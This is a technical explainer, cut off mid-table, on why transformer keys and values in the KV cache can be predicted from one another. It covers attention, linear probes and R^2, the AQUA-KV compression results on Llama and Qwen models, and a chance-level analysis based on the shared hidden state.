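# Why transformer keys and values can be predicted from one another, and what this says about attention

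## Keys, values and how their predictability is measured

Most large language models are transformers, neural networks that process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). A transformer's central component, attention, carries information from earlier tokens to the current one. For each token, every attention layer computes a vector called a key, which helps determine how much information later tokens take from this one, and a vector called a value, which contains the information they receive. A model generating text keeps all of these vectors in memory, and for long texts they can take up more space than the model itself.

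*Cache Me If You Must* (Shutova, Malinovskii et al., 2025) presents a way to compress this store, based on the finding that simple linear formulas predict many of the stored vectors from others. Interpreting this finding requires knowing how a transformer produces keys and values, and what it takes for one vector to predict another.

### One token through one attention layer

A transformer keeps one vector for each token, called the hidden state. It starts as an embedding, a learned list of numbers that represents the token, and each layer adds its output to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Shutova's team measured predictability on Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta with 28 layers and a hidden state of 3,072 coordinates.

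An attention layer first normalises the hidden state. In the common version, RMSNorm, it divides the vector by the root mean square of its coordinates and multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale. Write $h_i$ for the normalised hidden state of token $i$. The layer then multiplies $h_i$ by three weight matrices, whose entries stay fixed once training ends, to get a query, a key and a value:

$$q_i = h_i W_Q, \qquad k_i = h_i W_K, \qquad v_i = h_i W_V.$$

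The rest of the procedure comes from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer. For the current token $i$ and each token $j$ up to and including $i$, the layer takes the dot product of query and key and divides it by the square root of their length $d$. A softmax function turns the resulting scores into attention weights, which are positive and add up to 1:

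$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}.$$

For instance, scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three tokens become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ keeps the weights from becoming too uneven. If the coordinates of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d$. With 64 coordinates and no division, scores would typically differ by 8 or more, and nearly all the weight would fall on one token. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that the gradients, which a network uses to learn, then become too small to be useful.

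Finally, the layer forms the weighted sum of the values, multiplies it by an output matrix $W_O$ and adds the result to the hidden state $x_i$ as it stood before normalisation:

$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} v_j, \qquad x_i \leftarrow x_i + o_i W_O.$$

A feed-forward network, which works on each token separately, makes a further addition, and the next layer starts from the sum.

Keys and values thus have the same origin but different uses. Elhage and colleagues stress that these uses separate cleanly: queries and keys alone determine which tokens a layer reads from, and, given the attention weights, the values and the output matrix alone determine what the layer moves. These formulas don't require $W_K$ and $W_V$ to pick out the same features of $h_i$, so a model could in principle use one set of features to find a token and a different set as the content to move.

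### Heads, shared heads and position

A layer runs several copies of this procedure in parallel. Each copy, called a head, has its own small query, key and value matrices. The original transformer had a hidden state of 512 coordinates and 8 heads per layer, each working with vectors of 64 coordinates. The layer is usually described as concatenating the heads' outputs and multiplying the result by $W_O$. Elhage and colleagues point out that this is the same as multiplying each head's output by its own block of $W_O$ and adding the results, so the heads in a layer work independently.

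Many current models have fewer key and value heads than query heads. Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2023) introduced this design in *GQA* as grouped-query attention, in which each group of query heads shares one key head and one value head. The design is the same as ordinary multi-head attention when there are as many groups as query heads, and the same as the earlier multi-query attention when there is only one group. They converted T5-XXL, a large text model, by averaging the key matrices and the value matrices within each group and then training for a further 5% of the original steps. Using eight groups cut the time per sample from 1.51 to 0.28 seconds, while the average score on seven summarisation, translation and question-answering datasets went from 47.2 to 47.1. A single group was slightly faster, at 0.24 seconds, and scored 46.6.

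Llama-3.2-3B has 24 query heads in each layer but only 8 key heads and 8 value heads, with 128 coordinates per head. For each token, a layer therefore computes 1,024 key coordinates and 1,024 value coordinates from the 3,072 coordinates of $h_i$.

The formulas so far contain no information about word order beyond the rule that a token draws only on itself and on what precedes it. Most current models supply the order through rotary position encoding (RoPE), which Su, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *RoFormer*, proposed. The model splits each query and key into pairs of coordinates, treats each pair as a point in a plane and rotates it by an angle proportional to the token's position. The pairs turn at different speeds. With the usual settings, the fastest moves by nearly one radian per token and the slowest by about a ten-thousandth of a radian. If $R_i$ is the rotation for position $i$, the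 dot product in the score becomes

$$(q_i R_i)(k_j R_j)^\top = q_i R_{i-j}\, k_j^\top,$$

because turning forward by $i$ steps and back by $j$ steps amounts to turning by the difference. Position therefore enters attention only as the distance between two tokens, and the rotation leaves the length of each vector unchanged, as *Higher-Dimensional Rotary Position Embedding* (2026) sets out. Values receive no rotation. A stored key can thus differ between two occurrences of a token simply because they stand at different places in the text, even where the hidden state is the same.

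### Why models store keys and values

A language model generates text one token at a time. To process each new token, it uses the keys and values of all earlier tokens at every layer. These vectors do not change as the text grows, because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so later tokens cannot alter its hidden states. Software therefore computes each key and value once and stores it in the KV cache. It does not store old queries, because the model uses each query only at the step that produces it.

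The saving in computation costs memory. Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, give the size per token as

$$2 \times \text{layers} \times \text{key-value heads} \times \text{coordinates per head} \times \text{bytes per number},$$

where the 2 counts keys and values. For Google's Gemma 3-4B, this comes to 136 kilobytes per token. For Llama-3.2-3B, with 2 bytes (16 bits) per number, it is $2 \times 28 \times 8 \times 128 \times 2 = 114{,}688$ bytes. At the model's maximum length of about 131,000 tokens, the cache for a single text reaches 15 gigabytes, more than twice the size of the model's weights. The model must also read the cache back from memory for every token it generates, and Ainslie and colleagues identify this traffic as a severe bottleneck. Engineers thus had a practical motive for finding out how much of the cache one can infer from the rest.

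### Fitting and scoring a linear probe

Linear probes can measure this predictability. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) attached small linear classifiers to the layers of image-recognition networks to see how easily they could read an image's class from each layer. A probe has its own weights, and fitting it doesn't change the network. They compared probes to thermometers placed at many points at once.

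When the target is a key or value vector, the probe is a linear regression. Let $u_t$ be the source vector for token $t$, for example its keys at one layer, and $y_t$ the target vector, for example its keys at the next layer. The probe predicts

$$\hat{y}_t = u_t B + c,$$

with one matrix $B$ and one offset $c$ for all tokens. Fitting means choosing them to minimise the summed squared error over a sample of text, usually with a small penalty on large entries in $B$ to keep the solution stable. No gradual training is necessary, because the best $B$ has an exact formula. If the rows of $U$ and $Y$ are the source and target vectors after subtraction of their averages, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty, then

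$$B = (U^\top U + \lambda I)^{-1} U^\top Y.$$

Shutova and colleagues ran Llama-3.2-3B on 256 random sequences of 8,192 tokens from RedPajama, a public collection of text for training language models. They fitted their probes on 224 of the sequences, about 1.8 million tokens, and scored them on the other 32.

Probes are scored on separate text to detect overfitting, since a probe that has merely memorised its sample fails on new text. A probe with at least as many source coordinates as examples can generally reproduce any targets exactly, even random noise, and Alain and Bengio warn that measurements from such an overfitted probe would be meaningless.

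The usual score is explained variance, or $R^2$. It compares the probe's squared error with the error from guessing the average target vector $\bar{y}$ every time:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_t \lVert y_t - \hat{y}_t \rVert^2}{\sum_t \lVert y_t - \bar{y} \rVert^2}.$$

A perfect prediction scores 1, and one that does only as well as always guessing the average scores 0. A least-squares probe with an offset cannot score below 0 on the text used to fit it. It can score below 0 on held-out text, which means that always guessing the average would have done better, as Hawinkel, Waegeman and Maere (2023) explain in *The out-of-sample $R^2$*.

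The comparison with the average matters for keys and values because some of their coordinates may have a constant offset. If a coordinate is close to 8 for every token, a probe that always outputs 8 has a small absolute error but captures nothing about how tokens differ, so its $R^2$ is no higher than zero.

The difference $y_t - \hat{y}_t$ is the remainder, the part of the true vector that the probe misses. An $R^2$ of 0.9 means that the remainder has 10% of the target's variance, and an $R^2$ of 0.5 means that it has half. Because variance is a squared quantity, the typical error shrinks more slowly than the variance. If a coordinate usually lies about 2 units from its average, the probe's typical error is 1.4 units at an $R^2$ of 0.5, which is 71% of the error from guessing the average. The error falls to 0.63 units at an $R^2$ of 0.9 and to 0.2 units at 0.99. A score of 0.5 is therefore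 clear evidence of a relationship between two sets of vectors, but the prediction would be a poor substitute for the real vector.

$R^2$ also gives the most weight to the directions in which the target varies most, whether or not attention makes much use of them.

Rotary encoding complicates the probing of keys because the rotation changes with position, while a probe applies the same matrix at every position. Shutova and colleagues predicted more accurately from keys taken before the rotation than from keys taken after it.

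### Unlike in numbers, yet perfectly predictable

A linear probe can predict one vector from another with a high $R^2$ even when the two look very different. Suppose a key has two coordinates, $(a, b)$, and the value for the same token is always $(-10b,\ 3a + 2b)$. Three tokens with keys $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(2, 1)$ then have values $(0, 3)$, $(-10, 2)$ and $(-10, 8)$. No coordinate of a value matches its counterpart in the key, and each value is far from its key. The probe still predicts the values without error, because the same linear rule holds for every token. Shutova and colleagues did not expect related cache vectors to be numerically close, and a simple check confirmed that they were not.

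We have a particular reason to expect such mismatches in a transformer, because the coordinates a head uses for its values are largely arbitrary. If we multiply $W_V$ by any invertible matrix $A$ and the head's block of $W_O$ by $A^{-1}$, the stored values change, but the two factors cancel and what the head adds to the residual stream stays the same. Two heads could therefore carry identical information but store it as numbers that look unrelated.

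Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) show in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that recoding the source vectors with any invertible linear transformation does not change the $R^2$ of a linear least-squares fit. They considered this a drawback in a general measure of similarity, because the relative scale of different directions is consistent across trained networks and useful in practice. But it is desirable when measuring what can be recovered from a stored vector.

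Prediction also doesn't have to work in both directions. If a target vector keeps only the first of a source's two coordinates, the source predicts the target perfectly, but the target helps predict the missing coordinate only if the two coordinates are correlated. Predicting keys from values and predicting values from keys are therefore separate measurements, and either can score well while the other scores poorly.

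Shutova and colleagues ended their paper by asking why language models learn keys and values that can be predicted from one another. They suggested that the answer might reveal redundancy among attention heads, which would mean that attention does less than its size suggests.

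## Predicting the cache from earlier layers, past tokens and the other role

Shutova and colleagues came to that question while trying to shrink the KV cache. A common way to do this is quantization, which replaces each 16-bit number with the nearest of a few allowed levels and stores only that level's label. Two bits per number allow only four levels, and the resulting rounding errors can badly damage a model's output. But if a formula supplies most of a vector, software only has to round the remainder. The remainder varies less than the full vector, so the four levels can be closer together, which reduces the rounding error. Shutova and colleagues used the probes to find out which formulas would be useful, and built a compression method, AQUA-KV, on them.

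### What predicts what in Llama-3.2-3B

In the survey, researchers tried to predict each layer's keys, and separately its values, from other vectors in the cache. Some probes used the same token's keys or values from one, two or three layers earlier. Others used the keys or values of the one to three preceding tokens in the same layer. The rest predicted keys from the same layer's values, or values from its keys, with or without the previous layer's vectors. The researchers left out later layers and tokens because a model generating text has not yet computed them when the prediction is made.

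Constant offsets in the keys and values don't raise the probes' $R^2$, but they do affect how well compression works, which becomes important below.

Given only the previous layer's keys, the probe predicted a layer's keys about as accurately as 2-bit quantization reproduces them. The previous layer's values explained more than half the variance in a layer's values. Vectors from two or three layers back did worse, and including them as inputs alongside the previous layer's vectors made almost no difference, because they contain little information about the current layer's vectors that the previous layer's lack.

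Keys and values of the same layer also predicted each other well, though values were harder to predict overall. Shutova and colleagues attribute these results to neighbouring layers reading nearly the same hidden state and to each layer computing its keys and values from a single input.

Preceding tokens helped little. The researchers note that adjacent tokens share some information, but one previous token was not enough to capture it, and a probe that used many tokens or a more flexible form would take up too much memory to be useful. The result therefore applies to linear rules that use little memory and span up to three tokens, and doesn't rule out similarities between tokens further apart.

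Keys are easier than values to predict from the previous layer in two video models, HY-WorldPlay and MAGI-1, as they are in Llama, a text model. The video models generate a video piece by piece and keep a KV cache of earlier frames, in which each token stands for a small patch of the picture. *CORAL-KV* (Ge, Haridas and colleagues, 2026) fitted linear maps between neighbouring layers of both models. The previous layer's keys explained 94% of the variance of the keys in HY-WorldPlay and 89% in MAGI-1. The previous layer's values explained 85% and 65% of the variance of the values, and adding the current layer's keys raised this to 97% and 82%.

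The result for preceding tokens, however, depends on the data. The same spot in successive video frames usually shows nearly the same thing, while successive words usually differ. In *TempoKV*, Hu, Mo and colleagues (2026) predicted a patch's key from the keys at the same position in earlier frames, with an average cosine similarity of 0.877 to the true keys. Cosine similarity measures whether two vectors point the same way, and it isn't comparable with $R^2$ because a constant offset can raise it. For values, the average was only 0.637, but it rose to 0.881 when the probe also received the patch's current key.

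### From explained variance to bits

To see what a given $R^2$ is worth in memory, suppose that a coordinate follows a normal (Gaussian) distribution with variance $\sigma^2$. Information theory sets a lower limit on the average squared error of any method that stores it in $b$ bits:

$$D = \sigma^2\, 2^{-2b}.$$

Each additional bit can cut the squared error to a quarter. A probe leaves a remainder with variance $(1-R^2)\sigma^2$, so storing the remainder with the same error takes fewer bits. The saving per number is

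$$\Delta b = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 \frac{1}{1-R^2}.$$

An $R^2$ of 0.5 saves half a bit, 0.75 saves one bit and 0.89 saves about 1.6 bits. These figures are idealised, because real cache coordinates are not exactly Gaussian and the formula treats each coordinate separately. The formula also understates the saving when $R^2$ is an average over layers that differ a lot. If one layer has an $R^2$ of 0.6 and another 0.96, they save 0.7 and 2.3 bits, or 1.5 on average, but the formula gives only 1.1 for their mean $R^2$ of 0.78.

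Shutova and colleagues used the performance of real quantizers as a more practical benchmark. They report that 1-bit quantizers usually explain 0.75 of the variance and 2-bit quantizers 0.89. The 1-bit figure equals the theoretical limit, but the limit for 2 bits is about 0.94, so a probe that explains as much variance as a real 2-bit quantizer saves somewhat less than two bits in theory.

The comparison with 2-bit quantization may overstate how well the previous layer predicts keys. Ge and colleagues put the explained variance for Llama-3.2-3B at only about 80%, which is closer to the 1-bit reference point and would save 1.2 bits. Either estimate leaves substantial error. At an $R^2$ of 0.8, the typical error is still 45% of the error from always guessing the average key.

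### How AQUA-KV uses the predictions

The method goes through the layers from bottom to top. It stores the first layer on its own, since there is nothing below to predict it from. Write $\hat K_\ell$ and $\hat V_\ell$ for the keys and values of layer $\ell$ as rebuilt from storage, $f_K$ and $f_V$ for the linear predictors of that layer, and $Q$ for rounding. At every later layer the method computes

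$$\hat K_\ell = f_K(\hat K_{\ell-1}) + Q\big(K_\ell - f_K(\hat K_{\ell-1})\big),$$

$$\hat V_\ell = f_V(\hat V_{\ell-1}, \hat K_\ell) + Q\big(V_\ell - f_V(\hat V_{\ell-1}, \hat K_\ell)\big).$$

The method stores only the rounded remainders. Suppose a key coordinate is 5.0 and the predictor gives 4.2. The remainder is 0.8. If the nearest level is 1.0, the method stores the label for 1.0 and later rebuilds the coordinate as 4.2 + 1.0 = 5.2.

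The predictors take rebuilt vectors as input because the exact ones have been discarded by the time the model reads its cache. This also stops errors from accumulating over the layers. A rounding error in one layer makes the prediction for the next layer slightly worse, but the method computes the next remainder against that worse prediction, which corrects for it. The error in each rebuilt vector therefore comes only from rounding its own remainder.

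The predictors are ordinary regressions, fitted one layer at a time on reconstructed inputs. A layer's keys and values can't both be predicted from each other, because one has to be available first. Shutova and colleagues used the keys as an additional input for predicting the values because the values were harder to predict. For Llama-3.2-3B, the predictors' matrices take up 162 mebibytes, about 1% of the uncompressed cache for a text of maximum length.

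### What the predictors contribute

Most of the tests used a quantizer called HIGGS. It randomly rotates each group of 1,024 numbers to make them roughly Gaussian, then rounds them to a grid designed for that distribution. The main measure was perplexity on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. A perplexity of 7 means the model's predictions are on average as uncertain as an even choice among seven tokens, so lower is better. The researchers also report the average score on 14 long-text tasks from the LongBench benchmark, where higher is better, for a version of the model trained to follow instructions.

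| Llama-3.2-3B, cache at about 2 bits per number | Perplexity | LongBench |
|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed cache (16 bits) | 6.98 | 44.47 |
| HIGGS without predictors | 7.47 | 43.25 |
| AQUA-KV with HIGGS | 7.03 | 44.26 |
| No key predictor | 7.50 | 42.92 |
| No value predictor | 7.06 | 43.91 |
| Values from previous values only | 7.04 | 44.23 |
| Values from current keys only | 7.04 | 44.28 |
| Small neural networks as predictors | 7.03 | 44.61 |
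| Linear predictors of rank 256 | 7.22 | 44.30 |
| Keys taken after the rotary encoding | 7.05 | 44.13 |
| Constant offsets only | 7.24 | 42.83 |

The predictors close about 90% of the perplexity gap between 2-bit HIGGS and the uncompressed cache. AQUA-KV uses slightly more memory here, 2.16 bits per number compared with 2.02 for HIGGS, partly because it stores the first layer at 4 bits. With that layer at 2 bits, it still reaches a perplexity of 7.05. LongBench differences of a few tenths mean little, since the uncompressed model scored 44.47 in one of the paper's comparisons and 44.61 in another.

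HIGGS alone needs 3 bits to reach a perplexity of 7.05, so the predictors save nearly one bit per number on this model. The Gaussian formula gives a similar saving of roughly one bit, the average of 1.2 to 1.6 bits for keys and a little over half a bit for values. The saving was somewhat smaller on the larger Llama models. The perplexity of 2-bit AQUA-KV fell between those of 2-bit and 3-bit HIGGS for both the 8-billion-parameter model (5.72, against 5.89 and 5.66) and the 70-billion-parameter one (2.62, against 2.77 and 2.57).

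The predictors helped much more with cruder quantizers. With Quanto, which rounds to evenly spaced levels, perplexity was 21.56 without predictors and 10.33 with them.

Nearly all of the benefit came from predicting the keys. Removing the key predictor raised perplexity from 7.03 to 7.50, no better than using no predictors, while removing the value predictor raised it only to 7.06. This is partly because keys are easier to predict, but errors in keys also do more harm. Hu and colleagues point out that a wrong key alters the scores before the softmax and can change which tokens the layer reads from, whereas a wrong value alters only the content it reads. In AQUA-KV, errors in the keys also carry over into the predicted values. The ablation therefore can't separate how predictable keys are from how much their accuracy matters.

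In *LowRAM*, Delgado, Hazard and colleagues (2026) tested the same pairs of sources and targets on another model, Mistral-7B. They trained small neural networks to rebuild either keys or values and stored corrections only for the tokens with the largest errors, using the same memory budget for every pair. Rebuilding values generally preserved more of the LongBench score than rebuilding keys, and rebuilding values from the same layer's keys preserved the most. Reconstruction error was only weakly related to the loss in score. This may be partly because they compared raw squared errors, and keys and values differ in scale. Still, the result is a reason not to treat $R^2$ as a measure of how much of a model's behaviour a prediction preserves.

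The value predictor gave a perplexity of 7.04 with either previous values or current keys alone, and 7.03 with both. Perplexity on this model was hardly sensitive to value prediction, so the similar scores don't show that the two inputs contain the same information. In the video models, where Ge and colleagues measured explained variance directly, adding the current keys helped a great deal.

Replacing each linear map with a two-layer neural network more than tripled the memory for the predictors, to 540 mebibytes, but left perplexity at 7.03. This suggests that the vectors have no strong nonlinear dependencies that a small network could learn. Restricting the linear maps to rank 256, which forces every prediction to pass through 256 numbers, raised perplexity to 7.22 and lost more than 40% of the gain. The predictable part of the cache is therefore spread over many directions.

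Predicting keys after the rotary encoding instead of before it raised perplexity only from 7.03 to 7.05, even though a single fixed matrix can't match the required mapping at every position. A matrix $B$ that maps one unrotated key to another would have to become $R_i^\top B R_i$ at position $i$.

### Gains that come from constant offsets

The last row of the table is a control in which the predictor ignores its input and always outputs the same vector, so its $R^2$ is zero by definition. Perplexity still fell from 7.47 to 7.24, about half of AQUA-KV's total improvement.

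An offset matters because HIGGS scales its levels to the overall size of the numbers it rounds, including any part that never changes. If a group of numbers has variance $\sigma^2$ and an average squared offset of $\mu^2$, the rounding error grows with $\sigma^2 + \mu^2$. Subtracting the offset first then saves

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\left(1 + \frac{\mu^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

bits per number, by the same arithmetic as before. When $\mu^2$ is three times $\sigma^2$, this comes to a whole bit, although no vector has predicted any other.

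Such offsets occur mostly in keys. *KIVI* (2024), a paper on another compression method, reports that the same few coordinates of the keys have very large magnitudes at every token, and that values show no comparable pattern.

Linear prediction, beyond subtracting constants, still accounts for a good part of the result on Llama. Subtracting constants reduced the gap to the uncompressed model from 0.49 to 0.26, and the full linear predictors reduced it to 0.05. On LongBench, subtracting constants alone brought no improvement.

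The Qwen models are a harder case because their key projections have an explicit bias, a learned constant that the layer adds to every key. According to *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025), entries of this bias are as large as 402 in absolute value in a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. In the same study, compressing the cache to 4 bits lowered the average score of a Qwen-derived reasoning model with 7 billion parameters from 63.30 to 7.52 on mathematics, science and coding tests. When the researchers rounded the keys before adding the bias, the score was 61.59.

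Zhang (2026), in *Fast 4-bit KV-Cache Decoding on Hopper GPUs Without FP4 Hardware*, also traces the failures of compressed Qwen2.5 models to a constant key bias and largely repairs them by subtracting the average key. This subtraction leaves attention exactly as it was. If every key, after rotation, contains the same vector $\mu$, then a query's score for every token contains the same term $q_i \cdot \mu$, and the softmax cancels it:

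$$\frac{e^{s_{ij} + c}}{\sum_m e^{s_{im} + c}} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_m e^{s_{im}}}.$$

A component can therefore dominate the stored keys and have no influence on what attention does. (A bias that the layer adds before the rotation is a slightly different matter, because it turns with position and can favour some distances over others. Software can still leave it out of storage and add it back later.)

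AQUA-KV's most impressive results are on Qwen, and offsets probably explain a large share of them. These are the perplexities from Shutova and colleagues:

| Cache | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 6.98 | 6.13 |
| HIGGS, 2 bits | 7.47 | 8.08 |
| HIGGS, 3 bits | 7.05 | 7.20 |
| HIGGS, 4 bits | 7.01 | 6.88 |
| KIVI, about 2 bits | 9.34 | 7.02 |
| AQUA-KV, about 2 bits | 7.03 | 6.17 |

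At 4 bits, HIGGS is almost lossless on Llama but 0.75 above the uncompressed model on Qwen, as we would expect if a large offset were inflating the rounding error. KIVI gives each key coordinate its own range of levels, so a coordinate that stays between 398 and 406 gets four levels within those 8 units, and the offset adds little rounding error. KIVI is far worse than HIGGS on Llama but better on Qwen2.5-7B.

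We can roughly estimate how much of the Qwen gain comes from something other than prediction. If Qwen's keys and values are about as predictable as Llama's, and prediction saves 1 to 1.6 bits per number, then AQUA-KV at 2 bits should perform like HIGGS at 3 to 3.6 bits, with a perplexity between 7.20 and 6.88. Its actual perplexity was 6.17, so on these assumptions at least 0.7 of the total improvement of 1.91 has another source.

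Offsets are one possible explanation, and the first layer is another. Shutova and colleagues left Qwen's first layer unrounded, which raised the average to 2.48 bits per number, and Zhang found that keeping this layer at 16 bits was enough to restore most of the Qwen models that fail with an 8-bit cache. A constants-only control on Qwen, with the first layer also left unrounded, would show how much prediction contributes beyond these two factors, but Shutova and colleagues ran that control only on Llama.

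Offsets may not explain all of the failures on Qwen either. At 4 bits, KIVI matched AQUA-KV's perplexity on Qwen2.5-7B but scored 33.40 on LongBench, compared with AQUA-KV's 46.77. In a single run with the same model, Zhang found that rounding keys by coordinate, as KIVI does, avoided the collapse.

A compression gain is therefore an unreliable measure of how well one part of the cache predicts another. This doesn't affect the probe results, which exclude constant offsets by construction.

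### The authors' open question

Shutova and colleagues suggest that mutual predictability "may hint at some redundancy within LLM attention heads", but they did not design their experiments to test this. The key probe takes all eight key heads of a layer as one vector, so each predicted coordinate can draw on every head. A high $R^2$ therefore doesn't require any head to resemble another, because a head in the next layer could compute a mixture of features that the previous layer's heads hold separately. Every version of AQUA-KV also stores what the predictions miss, so its near-lossless results don't measure how a model would perform with the predictions alone. Shutova and colleagues write that what a probe recovers is not enough by itself, and they left the cause of the apparent redundancy to future work, hoping that finding it would lead to more efficient models that need no added predictors.

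## How much prediction follows from the shared hidden state

Some of the predictability that Shutova and colleagues found would exist in any transformer, because keys and values are computed from the same hidden state. We need to know how high an $R^2$ this alone can produce before we look for a cause in what models learn.

### Recomputing keys and values exactly

Software can recompute a token's cached key and value vectors from its hidden state at the start of a layer by repeating the layer's own steps. Qasim and colleagues tested this on six models with 135 million to 4 billion parameters, comparing the recomputed keys and values at each layer with the cache. In the five models whose layers all attend to the whole text, every number matched exactly. In the sixth, Gemma 3-4B, 29 of the 34 layers attend only to a window of recent tokens. The values matched there too, but the keys did not.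 The researchers attributed the mismatch to these layers counting positions from the start of the window.

Each of the six models also generated the same 30 tokens with and without a cache when it always chose the most probable next token. Without a cache, the software fed the whole text through the model again at every step. The test therefore confirms that the text and the weights determine the cache, but it doesn't use stored hidden states.

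Qasim and colleagues go further and conclude that one stored vector per token can serve all layers. On Gemma 3-4B, such a vector takes 5 kilobytes, compared with 136 kilobytes for the token's keys and values. The zero-error test doesn't support this conclusion, because it used a different hidden state for each layer. The pseudocode for their method, KV-Direct, also stores and retrieves hidden states layer by layer. Storing all 34 hidden states on Gemma would take 170 kilobytes per token, more than its keys and values take.

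*AnchorKV* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper that Qasim co-authored, explains that one vector is enough only if the software reruns the layers between that vector and the keys and values it is rebuilding. It has to run them on the whole preceding text, because attention in those layers draws on other tokens. Rebuilding the entire cache from one vector per token means running every layer except the last. The stored vector also has to be the input to the first layer, which is just the token's embedding and contains no more information than the token's number in the vocabulary. In this extreme case, KV-Direct amounts to keeping the text and processing it again.

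Li and colleagues therefore store hidden states at regular intervals and rerun the few layers between them. They confirmed exact reconstruction on 12 models. They also worked out when storing the hidden state at every layer would save memory. The cost relative to the cache is

$$\frac{d}{2 \times \text{key-value heads} \times \text{coordinates per head}},$$

where $d$ is now the width of the hidden state. The ratio ranges from 0.5 to 3.5 in the models they examined, and most are above 1. Llama-3.1-8B would need 256 kilobytes per token instead of 128. For Llama-3.2-3B the ratio is 3,072 / 2,048, or 1.5.

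Keys can be computed exactly from the hidden state, but with grouped-query attention the hidden state can't be recovered exactly from the keys. A layer of Llama-3.2-3B maps 3,072 hidden-state coordinates to 1,024 key coordinates, so many different hidden states produce the same keys. In models with ordinary multi-head attention, $W_K$ is often square. If it is also invertible, the keys determine the hidden state, and $v = k\,W_K^{-1} W_V$ gives the values without error, so the $R^2$ from keys to values is 1 whatever the model has learned. *XQuant* (Tomar, Hooper and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier method, Slim Attention, that stores only the keys because the values can be recovered from them, but warns that such inverses can be numerically unstable.

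### The best linear prediction of values from keys

When the keys have fewer coordinates than the hidden state, the quality of the prediction depends on the two weight matrices and on how the hidden state varies. Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of $h$, which records how much each coordinate varies across tokens and how each pair of coordinates varies together. Since $k = hW_K$ (before the rotation) and $v = hW_V$, the keys have covariance $W_K^\top \Sigma W_K$, and the covariance between keys and values is $W_K^\top \Sigma W_V$. Putting these into the regression formula for a probe, with no penalty and an unlimited amount of text, gives the best linear predictor of values from keys:

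$$B = (W_K^\top \Sigma W_K)^{-1}\, W_K^\top \Sigma W_V.$$

The share of variance it explains is

$$R^2 = \frac{\operatorname{tr}\!\big(W_V^\top \Sigma W_K\,(W_K^\top \Sigma W_K)^{-1}\,W_K^\top \Sigma W_V\big)}{\operatorname{tr}\!\big(W_V^\top \Sigma W_V\big)},$$

where tr, the trace, adds up the variances of the individual coordinates. To predict one head from another in the same layer, we only have to put in the matrices of those heads.

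The text enters the formula only through $\Sigma$. The $R^2$ is zero only if $W_K^\top \Sigma W_V = 0$. This differs from $W_K^\top W_V = 0$, which holds when the two matrices project the hidden state onto perpendicular directions.

### The level expected by chance

Suppose first that the hidden state varies equally in every direction, so that $\Sigma$ is a multiple of the identity matrix, and that both weight matrices are random and unrelated. The $R^2$ then has a simple geometric meaning. The columns of $W_K$ span a space of $r$ dimensions, where $r$ is the number of source coordinates, and $R^2$ is the share of the squared length of $W_V$'s columns that lies within this space. The squared length of a random vector divides equally, on average, among the $d$ perpendicular directions of the hidden state. The expected share is therefore

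$$\mathbb{E}[R^2] = \frac{r}{d}.$$

This is the chance level. The number of target coordinates doesn't affect it.

We can calculate the chance level from the models' dimensions alone. For a probe that uses all the keys in a layer of Llama-3.2-3B, it is 1,024 / 3,072, or about 0.33. Llama-3.1-8B has a hidden state of 4,096 coordinates and heads of 128 coordinates, so the chance level is about 0.03 for one source head and 0.16 for five. Individual random draws stay close to these averages. With one source head, the $R^2$ for a single target coordinate has a standard deviation of about 0.004.

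An $R^2$ of 0.3 is thus unremarkable for a whole-layer probe on the smaller model, but ten times the chance level for a single head on the larger one. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) give a related warning in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*. In their simulation, a probe recovered two underlying variables almost perfectly from about 100 features of an untrained network.

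### Uneven variance creates predictability

Real hidden states vary far more in some directions than in others, and this can raise $R^2$ well above $r/d$. Take a hidden state with two independent parts, $a$ and $b$, and let the key be $a+b$ and the value $a-b$. The weight vectors, $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$, are perpendicular. The covariance of key and value is the variance of $a$ minus that of $b$, and each of them has a variance equal to the sum of the two. Hence

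$$R^2 = \left(\frac{\sigma_a^2 - \sigma_b^2}{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2}\right)^2.$$

With the same weights, $R^2$ is 0 when $a$ and $b$ have equal variances and $(8/10)^2 = 0.64$ when their variances are 9 and 1. When $a$ varies much more than $b$, the key and the value both mostly reflect $a$, so each predicts most of the variance in the other.

The best prediction in the second case is 0.8 times the key, which leaves the remainder $0.6a - 1.8b$. The remainder has a variance of 3.6, out of the value's total of 10, and $b$ accounts for 90% of it. The probe has recovered most of the value's information about $a$ but little of its information about $b$, so an $R^2$ of 0.64 is misleading if later layers use the value mainly for $b$. Neither vector is redundant, because both are needed to determine $a$ and $b$.

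Uneven variance can also lower $R^2$ for particular weights. If the key is $a$ alone and the value is $a+b$, $R^2$ is 0.5 with equal variances, 0.9 if $a$ has variance 9 and $b$ has 1, and 0.1 the other way round. With random weights, however, the average goes up. Let $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_d$ be the variances of the hidden state along its principal directions, which are perpendicular and uncorrelated. A standard approximation for large random matrices gives

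$$R^2 \approx \frac{\sum_i \lambda_i\, s_i}{\sum_i \lambda_i}, \qquad s_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i + \kappa}, \qquad \sum_i s_i = r.$$

Here $s_i$ is the share of direction $i$ that the source recovers, and the last equation determines $\kappa$. The shares add up to the number of source coordinates, but directions with high variance have above-average shares. When all variances are equal, the formula reduces to $r/d$.

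The next table applies it to three hypothetical hidden states. All the figures are calculations with random weights, and none is a measurement.

| Source of the prediction | Even spread | A tenth of the directions hold half the variance | One direction holds 71% of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
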